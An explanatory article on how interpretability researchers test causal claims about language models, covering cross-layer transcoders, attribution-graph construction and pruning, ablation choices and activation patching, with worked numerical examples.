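# Testing causal claims from interpretability on the language model itself: pruning, patching and repeated interventions

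## What a causal claim about a language model says, and which model it is about

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs. Most mechanistic explanations are causal claims that one part of the network produces the answer by acting through another part. Researchers often reach such claims by studying a second network, called a replacement model, whose parts are easier to read than those of the base model, the original language model whose behaviour they want to explain. Because the explanation then involves two models, it is easy to lose track of which one the evidence concerns. Whether a causal claim about the base model is true depends on what happens when researchers change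 the base model's own activations.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream.

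Attention heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector that the model keeps at each position. An attention head carries information from one position to another. Its query-key (QK) circuit sets how much each earlier position counts, and its output-value (OV) circuit sets what the head copies across. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small, ordinary neural network that works on each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input.

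Every component writes to the same stream, so any component can in principle affect any later one. According to *MechRL* (2026), GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers, with roughly 32,000 possible connections among them.

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, each with many unrelated functions. Single neurons are not much better, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, where two independent on-off quantities f₁ and f₂ share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h gives back f₁, and the positive part of −h gives back f₂. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then zero. If each is on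 for one input in a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. Sharing therefore causes few errors when the quantities are rarely on, but h itself is still a mixture of the two.

Researchers therefore train sparse networks that unpack activations into features. A feature is a sparsely active unit, learned from activations, that often, but not always, corresponds to a concept people can name. For example, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, included in its group of "Michael Jordan" features one that activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

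A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues recount that an early definition took directions in activation space as the nodes and the weights between them as the edges, and that later authors loosened it to cover almost any subgraph whose edges have some kind of score. Whatever the units, anyone who proposes a circuit claims that the parts inside it produce the behaviour, that they do so along the connections drawn, and that the rest of the model matters little for it.

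### Association, effect and pathway

Suppose a component is active whenever a model is about to name a sport. Its activity is then associated with that behaviour. An effect claim is the stronger claim that changing the component changes the behaviour. A pathway claim adds that the component acts through another component. People tend to confuse the three, but each needs its own evidence.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, to show what different kinds of evidence establish. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, one can decode refusal from that layer. This does not mean the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may represent another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes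 the refusal rate, this rules out that explanation and shows that the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). Experiments have also found associations with little effect. In work on formal languages cited by *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), learned features tracked readable properties of the input but had little influence on the computation.

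*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines causal pathways exactly. A variable Y is a direct cause of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes X. An indirect cause acts through a chain of direct causes. By this standard, nearly every component of a transformer could count as a direct cause of nearly everything downstream, so a useful pathway claim has to be about the size of an influence on stated prompts.

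The claim that A affects the output through B takes more than one intervention to support. Changing A and changing B may each alter the output even if A has no effect on B. The experimenter has to change A and check that B changes, then change A again while holding B at its normal value. If the effect on the output shrinks, some of it went through B; otherwise, A affects the output by another route.

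Joshi and colleagues also discuss counterfactual claims, which say whether the same prompt would have produced a different output under an intervention that nobody performed. They consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems to be less of a problem for an edit of raw activations, which researchers can run on the same prompt, than for an edit meant to represent a human concept such as honesty.

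### Ablation and activation patching

A factual-recall prompt can illustrate the two basic interventions used throughout the field. Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer research model that assigns 65% probability to "basketball" after the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or another uninformative value. The experimenter first runs the prompt unchanged and records the 65% probability of "basketball", then runs it again with the component's activation replaced and lets the rest of the network compute from the new value. A large fall in the probability shows that the component mattered on this prompt, though the size of the fall can depend on the replacement value.

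Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a run on another input. An experimenter might run "Fact: Serena Williams plays the sport of", save the component's activation at the last token of the name, and insert it at the matching place in the Jordan run. If this makes "tennis" more likely and "basketball" less likely, the component carries information about the athlete or the athlete's sport, whereas ablation would have shown only that it carried something useful.

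The other input can also be a damaged copy of the same prompt. For factual questions that take several steps, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses a clean run, a corrupted run with random noise added to the representation of the subject, and a patched run, which is the clean run with one activation (token position i, layer l) swapped for its corrupted counterpart. The intervention effect is the drop in the probability of the correct answer o:

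IE(i, l) = P_clean(o) − P_patched(o)

With made-up figures, a fall from 0.65 to 0.25 would give an effect of 0.40.

In the Jordan case, Ameisen and colleagues intervened on groups of features that play similar roles on the prompt, which they call supernodes. Their analysis suggested two main routes to the answer, one from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that favour sports in general, and one from the name to features related to basketball. When they suppressed either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group in the 18-layer model itself, the score for "basketball" changed a great deal and the other group changed comparatively little. That supports an effect claim for each group. It also counts against a pathway claim, since neither group seems to work mainly through the other. The evidence is coarse, because the groups were assembled by hand and suppressing one still changed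 the other somewhat.

### Replacement models

The suggestion that there were two routes came from a replacement model. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for its MLP layers, so that interpretable features replace neurons that are hard to interpret.

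The substitution reduces accuracy. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model built on it had the same most likely next token as the base model on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the base model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. So for each prompt under study, they build a local replacement model. It adds back, as error terms, whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and it holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their base-model values. On that prompt, all its activations and outputs match the base model's exactly. The match holds for that input alone because the error terms are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes of the same procedure. The researchers then extract an attribution graph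 from the local replacement model. The graph's edges give the linear effect of one node on another for that prompt.

An exact match is weak evidence that the two models work alike, because the error terms guarantee a match even if the transcoder is useless.

Two systems can give the same output on every tested input and still compute it differently, as different sorting algorithms do. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example using transcoders. The base network computes the absolute value of each coordinate as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered that solution. But when one input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, was repeated to make up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on this input and produces the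 whole answer. The sparsity penalty in training favours this shortcut because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

The shortcut gives the right answer on the repeated input, so comparing outputs on that input would not expose it, but a small change to the input would. Slightly lowering the first coordinate reduces only the first output in the base network, whereas in the transcoder it weakens the memorized feature, which changes all three outputs.

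Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to put low confidence in it. He also gives a reason to think the problem is limited. A transcoder replaces one step of the computation and has to match the real activations after that step, and sorting programs forced to agree on their memory after every step would probably be the same program. This safeguard seems weaker for a CLT, because its features can skip layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The CLT graph also lost a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. To the extent that the base model contains that chain, the CLT graph misdescribes the model. Shi and colleagues accordingly distinguish the claim that a substitute preserves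 behaviour from the claim that an account of the features predicts the results of changes the account was not fitted to.

### Which model to perturb

The local replacement model is a convenient place to test an edge in an attribution graph, say from feature A to feature B, but the result there is nearly certain in advance. The edge's value is A's activation multiplied by the weight of the link from A to B, and B's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Setting A to zero while holding the other sources fixed therefore lowers B's input by exactly the value of the edge. The test would give the same number even if the base model had no such link.

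Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) argue in *DifFRACT* that a perturbation in the local replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph came from that model. They therefore ablated features in the original network, the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The argument applies unchanged to language models because it depends on which model the graph came from.

Checks inside the replacement model catch programming errors and show how much the graph leaves out, but they don't test whether the base model works the way the graph describes. When Mazur and colleagues compared the sum of a target feature's incoming edges with the input those edges should account for, the average gap was 7.9% for image features and 5.1% for text features, mostly because their procedure discards very small edges. A fixed set of linear edges also doesn't represent what happens when a strong perturbation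 pushes features across their activation thresholds.

An intervention in the base model does test a claim about that model. The experimenter subtracts A's contribution from the real MLP output, lets the real later layers run, and measures B. If B hardly changes where the graph predicted a large fall, the graph is wrong about the base model at that point, unless the intervention itself was faulty. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test in the underlying model, but they kept the attention patterns frozen during those tests too, so the tests could not detect effects that run through altered attention. Researchers have little practical excuse for skipping this step because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, they can measure and manipulate every variable inside a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies.

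Passing such a test proves less than failing it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several different circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several algorithms that each matched the same network's internal causal structure perfectly. A successful intervention rules out only the explanations that predicted a different result.

### Rounds, and the order of work

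One intervention rarely settles much, so researchers intervene again. "Multi-round intervention" is not an established technical term, so here a round means one cycle of intervening, measuring and revising the hypothesis before choosing the next intervention. Changing twenty components in a single run counts as one intervention, and so does repeating the same edit at every token the model generates.

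The researcher starts with an attribution graph for a prompt, prunes it to a readable size and uses it to predict, for example, that suppressing A will reduce B and the answer by about a certain amount. The researcher then chooses an intervention and a measure of its effect, and runs the intervention in the base model. If the result differs from the prediction, the researcher looks for the cause, which may lie in the transcoder, the frozen attention, the intervention or other components that compensate. The next step is to test the whole circuit by model pruning, which means switching off components or connections in the base model and running what remains. Graph pruning, by contrast, only removes low-scoring nodes and edges from the graph and doesn't change any model. The researcher uses the results to revise the hypothesis and starts another round. Controls, such as the same intervention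 on randomly chosen features, and prompts held back from the earlier rounds then show whether the claim holds beyond the cases that suggested it.

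## Building and pruning an attribution graph from a replacement model

Building an attribution graph involves many choices, and most of them affect what the graph predicts. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), replace the base model's MLP layers with it, correct the resulting model to match the base model on one prompt, compute the edges, and discard most of them.

### The cross-layer transcoder

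A CLT has two sets of learned weights, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder at layer ℓ reads the residual stream x^ℓ and computes the activations a^ℓ of that layer's features:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc^ℓ corresponds to one feature, and the dot product of that row with x^ℓ is the feature's preactivation. JumpReLU keeps the preactivation if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a preactivation of 0.9 stays 0.9 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.

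The decoder turns the active features into a prediction ŷ^ℓ of the real MLP output y^ℓ:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ (ℓ' from 1 to ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) a^ℓ'

A feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In an ordinary per-layer transcoder, each feature writes only to its own layer and so has one decoder vector. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source training library, adds constant bias terms to the encoder and the decoder.

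Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT by minimizing the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

The first loss penalizes wrong predictions of the MLP outputs. The second penalizes active features. W_dec,i^ℓ is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and c sets how quickly it levels off. Because tanh flattens out at 1, a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty however active it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. One feature that writes to ten layers therefore adds about λ, whereas ten per-layer features doing the same job would add about 10λ. This probably partly explains why Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with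 per-layer transcoders.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable Anthropic model, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. Academic groups can now train CLTs at a smaller scale. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

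### From the CLT to a local replacement model

During training, the CLT read only the base model's own activations. In the replacement model, which computes attention as usual, it reads activations that its earlier errors have already altered, so errors compound from layer to layer. A single bad error can change the answer, so matching the base model's next token is a demanding test. Still, the 50% match rate is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain a particular answer, because on prompts of that difficulty the replacement model gives a different answer half the time.

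The local replacement model avoids the problem by fixing things up on one prompt:

1. The researchers run the base model on the prompt and record its residual stream, MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators.
2. They apply the encoder to the recorded stream to find out which features are active at each token position.
3. At each layer and position they subtract the CLT's prediction from the recorded MLP output. The difference, y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, becomes a constant error term that they add back.
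4. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the recorded values.

The freezing in the last step makes the later arithmetic simple. With the attention pattern fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions, each multiplied by the head's output-value matrix. Normalization divides a vector by a number that depends on the vector's size, so fixing that number turns normalization into division by a constant. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation thresholds.

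As a result, the graph can show what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Some newer graphs address this. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, offers graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention nodes and trace what made them attend from one position to another.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node. Each feature node represents a feature active at a particular token position. Embedding nodes represent the vectors that encode the prompt's tokens as they enter the model. Logit nodes represent candidate next tokens. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Error nodes represent the constant error terms, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because nothing in the graph explains them.

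Building an attribution graph requires choosing which candidate tokens to include. By default, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It can also start from the difference between two logits, which is useful for studying why the model prefers "basketball" to "football", for example.

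The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ (ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1) (W_dec,s^(ℓ_s→ℓ))ᵀ J_ℓ W_enc,t

Here ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers at which the two features read the stream. If the source reads at layer 3 and the target at layer 6, the sum covers what the source writes to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a change in the stream at the source's position affects the stream at the target's position, with the nonlinear parts held fixed. It adds up every route through residual connections and attention heads. A residual step leaves the vector unchanged, while an attention step multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's output-value matrix. J_ℓ leaves out routes through other features, so the edge measures only the direct effect.

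The factor a_s matters because virtual weights alone are poor evidence of a connection. Millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have large weights by accident. Ameisen and colleagues sampled features in the 18-layer model and examined the part of each virtual weight that passes directly through the residual stream. Even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion of the positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Multiplying by a_s, the source feature's activation, removes these connections from the graph whenever the source is inactive.

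A feature's incoming edges add up to its preactivation. This follows from how the local replacement model is put together:

- The target's preactivation is the dot product of its encoder row with the stream at its position.
- The stream is the sum of the token's embedding, the earlier attention outputs and the earlier MLP outputs.
- Each MLP output is exactly the sum of what the features write to it and the error term.
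- Each attention output is a fixed linear function of earlier streams, which one can split up in the same way.

Once nothing is left to split, the stream consists of embeddings, feature writes and error terms, each carried to the target's position by fixed matrices. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

where h_t is the preactivation. (The formula that Ameisen and colleagues print sums the virtual weights without the activations, apparently by oversight, since their text describes a sum of edges. If the transcoder has biases, they add a constant.)

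Suppose a target has four inputs. One feature has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.5, which gives an edge of +1.0. A second has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, which gives −0.6. An embedding contributes +0.4 and an error node +0.1. These add up to a preactivation of 0.9, which is above the target's threshold of 0.5, so the target is active.

Hanna and colleagues point out that a single backward pass (the computation that gives derivatives in training) yields all the edges into a target. Earlier methods ablated active features one at a time, running the model again for each. The backward pass takes less compute, and the edges it yields are exact direct effects, though only within the local replacement model.

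### Scoring and dropping nodes

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score each node by its influence on the logits through all paths and keep only the highest-scoring nodes.

They first replace every edge weight by its absolute value. They then divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that its inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with one row for each target and one column for each source. An entry of A is the share of the target's input that comes straight from the source. The entries of A² do the same for two-step paths, multiplying the shares along the way, and those of A³ for three-step paths. The influence matrix adds up all of them:

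B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series always ends, since edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and no path can be longer than the model is deep. A node's influence score is its entry in the logit's row of B. If there are several logits, one averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

In a toy graph with one logit, for example, the logit takes 0.75 of its input from feature f2 and 0.25 from an error node. Feature f2 takes half its input from feature f1 and half from the token embedding. Feature f1 takes all its input from the embedding.

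Node f2 has an influence of 0.75, since it reaches the logit by one edge. Node f1 has an influence of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The embedding reaches the logit through f2 alone (0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375) and through f1 and then f2 (1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375), so its total influence is 0.75. The error node has an influence of 0.25.

| Node | Influence on the logit | Running share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
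| f2 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Token embedding | 0.75 | 71% |
| f1 | 0.375 | 88% |
| Error node | 0.25 | 100% |

The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues sorts the nodes by influence and keeps those whose cumulative share of influence is at most 0.8. It keeps f2 and the embedding but drops f1, although f1 supplies half of f2's input. It then renormalizes the remaining nodes' inputs, so f2 seems to get all its input directly from the embedding. Anyone who based a hypothesis on the pruned graph would miss a real intermediate step in the local replacement model and have no reason to ablate f1 in the base model.

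Whether f1 stays depends on the exact pruning rule. On the *circuit-tracer* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the rule for the same default of 0.8 is to keep nodes with cumulative influence at or above the threshold. If that means the smallest set of nodes that reaches 0.8, then f1 stays, because f2 and the embedding reach only 0.71 without it. One node more or less at the boundary can matter in a small graph, but it seldom does in a graph with thousands of nodes.

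The 0.8 threshold isn't a share of the answer either, because the same flow counts again at every node it passes through. The scores in the example therefore add up to 2.125, and a long chain of features can account for much of the total. Ameisen and colleagues say the threshold corresponds only very roughly to a share of the influence on the logits, and that they picked it by hand to make graphs readable.

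The algorithm then prunes edges. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target's input by the target's influence, so in the unpruned toy graph the edge from f1 to f2 scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up 0.98 of the total score. With both default thresholds, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

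Taken literally, the first step of the pseudocode ranks all nodes together, including features, embeddings, error nodes and logits. Logits have no outgoing edges, so their influence is zero, they rank last, and the 0.8 rule deletes them, even though they are the outputs the graph is supposed to explain. A working version has to keep the logits regardless of their influence. The edge step does make an exception for them, by setting each logit's score to its token's probability. The pseudocode also multiplies B by the logit weights from the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero. The main text instead describes a weighted average of the logit rows, which gives the figures in the table above.

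The pseudocode does not exempt error nodes from pruning. In the toy graph, it removes the error node even though that node supplies a quarter of the logit's input, and the remaining graph looks like a complete explanation.

### Inhibition

Taking absolute values hides whether a source promotes its target or inhibits it. In the earlier example with a preactivation of 0.9, the four edges were +1.0, −0.6, +0.4 and +0.1. Their absolute values sum to 2.1, so the inhibiting feature (−0.6) accounts for 29% of the total and the embedding (+0.4) for 19%. Removing the inhibiting feature would raise the preactivation from 0.9 to 1.5, while removing the embedding would lower it to 0.5, right at the threshold.

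The problem gets worse along paths with several edges. Two inhibiting edges in a row amount to promotion, because the first feature suppresses a second that would have suppressed the third, but the influence score is the same as for two promoting edges. And if a feature promotes the answer by one route and inhibits it by another, the two effects may cancel, but the influence score adds them together. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, which removes the false credit but also removes the inhibitors.

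So the influence score can guide the choice of nodes, but predicting the direction of an effect requires the original signed edges. Even those edges miss any inhibition strong enough to keep a feature off, because an inactive feature has no node in the graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, list this among their open questions. They write that a graph explains why a model behaved as it did on a prompt, but not why it didn't behave differently, and they ask how to identify the suppressive edges that mattered.

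### Graph completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through unexplained error. The replacement score is the embeddings' influence on the logits divided by the combined influence of embeddings and error nodes. In the toy graph it is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75. The graph completeness score gives more partial credit, because it averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight for more influential nodes. If the logit has a weight of 1 and each feature is weighted by its influence score, the toy graph's completeness score is (0.75 × 1 + 1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.375) / 2.125, or about 0.88.

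Both scores can also reflect what pruning removes, if pruned nodes count as error. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. Removing f1 therefore turns half the input of f2 into error, which lowers the replacement score from 0.75 to 0.375 and the completeness score from 0.88 to about 0.64. Readers can tell from a low score that something is missing, which they could not tell from the pruned graph alone.

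Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses little. The default pruning leaves a graph that a person can read in one sitting, but about 30% of the input to its influential nodes comes from error or from what was pruned.

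The type of transcoder matters more for the replacement score than for completeness. On a prompt from a patent text, with default pruning, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while the per-layer graph had scores of 0.37 and 0.78. Per-layer graphs have longer paths, and each extra step can add error. Lindsey and colleagues also found that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2, even with roughly the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. These scores are not directly comparable with the figures for single pruned graphs because the models, prompts and pruning differ.

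Lindsey and colleagues compared two ways of making a graph sparse, training a sparser transcoder and pruning harder. Relying on either alone gave worse replacement scores for the same final size. They recommend training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as one wants in the final graph, then pruning the graph to remove the excess.

Neither score measures how closely the replacement model agrees with the base model. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the base model's. The KL divergence between them (zero when two probability distributions agree) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly too, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can also score high while using the wrong mechanism. The memorized feature in Olah's toy transcoder reproduces the right answer on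 its special input, so it leaves almost no error there and would score close to 1.

### From a pruned graph to a prediction

Pruning the graph does not involve running any model again, so it cannot produce evidence against the hypothesis. If a node survives pruning, this shows only that it has a large influence score in the local replacement model.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) uses a method that is easy to confuse with pruning an attribution graph. It keeps only a fixed number of a CLT's feature activations per prompt, runs the replacement model with those alone, and compares its output with the base model's. One of the tasks is indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On Llama-3.2-1B, the paper's best selection method had a KL divergence of 1.22 with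 50 feature activations and 0.85 with 200, compared with 1.59 and 1.32 for choosing the most active features. A selection of features can fail this test, and choosing by activation did clearly worse. But the experiment still runs the replacement model, so model pruning is needed to find out whether the base model depends on the selected features.

A pruned attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers usually have to simplify it further by hand before it suggests anything testable. For example, Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered on this prompt, and all three features promoted the same later features, so the researchers merged them into one supernode.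 They tried to automate such groupings but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

Completeness scores were deliberately not computed for the small diagrams drawn from the pruned graphs. These diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that the text is an addition problem. A published completeness score therefore applies only to the pruned graph, and the diagram beside it may account for much less.

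In the acronym diagram, the "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" supernodes each promote features for writing the word's first letter in the right place, and those features promote others for saying "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph cannot show because it holds attention patterns fixed.

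If the graph is right about the base model, suppressing "Digital" there should weaken the features for saying D and then those for saying "DA", and make "DAG" less likely. The features for the first letter of "Analytics" should change much less. The signed edges give the direction of each change and a rough ranking of the sizes. The experimenter still has to choose how strongly to suppress the supernode, and over which of the layers it writes to.

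## Choosing the intervention and the measure of its effect

There are dozens of ways to run an intervention such as "suppress the 'Digital' supernode in the base model". Before the first run, the experimenter has to decide which activations to change, what to replace them with, whether to start from a run that gives the right answer or one that doesn't, which prompts to use, and how to measure the effect. The replacement value determines what information the intervention removes. The starting run determines whether the result bears on necessity or on sufficiency, and the measure determines what counts as an effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the measure and the way of corrupting the prompt, and found that these choices could change which components seemed to matter. An experimenter who chooses after seeing the results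 can therefore pick the version that suits the hypothesis.

### What to insert

Researchers use at least five kinds of replacement value. The table follows the definitions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024).

| Ablation | Value inserted | Information removed | Unnatural state it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Everything about the input, plus the component's usual level | A value the component may never take |
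| Mean | The component's average over the task's prompts | Everything that varies between prompts | An in-between value that no prompt produces |
| Resample | Its value on a randomly chosen prompt | Everything about this prompt | A natural value that contradicts the rest of the run |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt that differs in a chosen respect | Mainly that respect | A smaller conflict of the same kind |
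| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on the task | Everything that varies between prompts | Possibly a value outside the component's normal range |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can worsen the model's performance. In deletion, later layers lose information they needed. In spoofing, the inserted value gives them false information, so they process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Measuring how much a component matters requires the effect of deletion alone, but the measured damage includes both.

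A small example shows how far zero and mean ablation can differ. Suppose component A has an activation of 9 on half the task's prompts and 11 on the other half, so its mean is 10. A later feature B computes ReLU(0.5 × A − 4), and each unit of B adds 2 to the right answer's score. On a prompt where A is 11, B is 1.5 and contributes 3 to the score.

- Zero ablation gives B an input of −4, which turns it off. The score falls by 3.
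- Mean ablation gives B an input of 1, so B falls from 1.5 to 1. The score falls by 1.

Under zero ablation, A accounts for all of B's contribution, and under mean ablation it accounts for a third. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. B's bias of −4 makes sense only if A is usually around 10, and zero ablation removes that usual level along with the information. Mean ablation measures only the effect of A's difference from its usual level on this prompt. However, the mean may be a value that A never takes. If A were 0 on half the prompts and 20 on the rest, for example, the mean would still be 10.

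Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss, where the loss measures how far its predictions are from the intact model's. No constant contains any information about the particular prompt, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its expected loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

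They compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary, John and the drink, in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation gives the lowest damage by construction, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing. The ranking of components under optimal ablation was also the closest to the ranking under counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. These results cover one task in one small model, and the optimal constant has to be found again for every task.

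These comparisons leave out an advantage of using zero to test an attribution graph, which is that the weight of an edge is exactly the change the graph predicts if its source goes to zero. If the experimenter inserts a value r instead, the predicted change is (a − r) · w, where a is the source's activation and w the virtual weight, so comparing the result with the printed edge weight would be an error.

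Zero is also a more ordinary value for a transcoder feature than for an attention head, because transcoder features are sparse and almost all of them are already zero on any given token. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score answers), describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction, which seems too strong for sparse features. Still, turning off one feature while leaving on the features that are usually active with it can produce a combination that never occurs without the intervention.

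Feature edits need one more precaution. If h is the real activation, z the feature activations, D the decoder, b a constant and e the part the features fail to reconstruct, then h = b + Dz + e. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey, recommend an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited set of feature activations. The alternative is to insert b + Dz′, which throws e away, so the measured effect mixes the edit with reconstruction damage. With an error as large as that of the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, that damage could easily exceed the effect of a single feature.

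### Breaking a working run or repairing a broken one

Patching uses two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one on which it doesn't. Noising runs the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted run. If the behaviour disappears, the activation was necessary for it. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and inserts an activation from the clean run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it.

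Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two procedures are not symmetric. In their stylized example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the pair and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

Noising finds every part, because corrupting either word's embedding, the head's output or the neuron's activation destroys the answer. With denoising, only restoring the neuron's activation recovers the answer, because its saved value already contains the results of everything before it. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but the other word is still random, so the neuron stays off.

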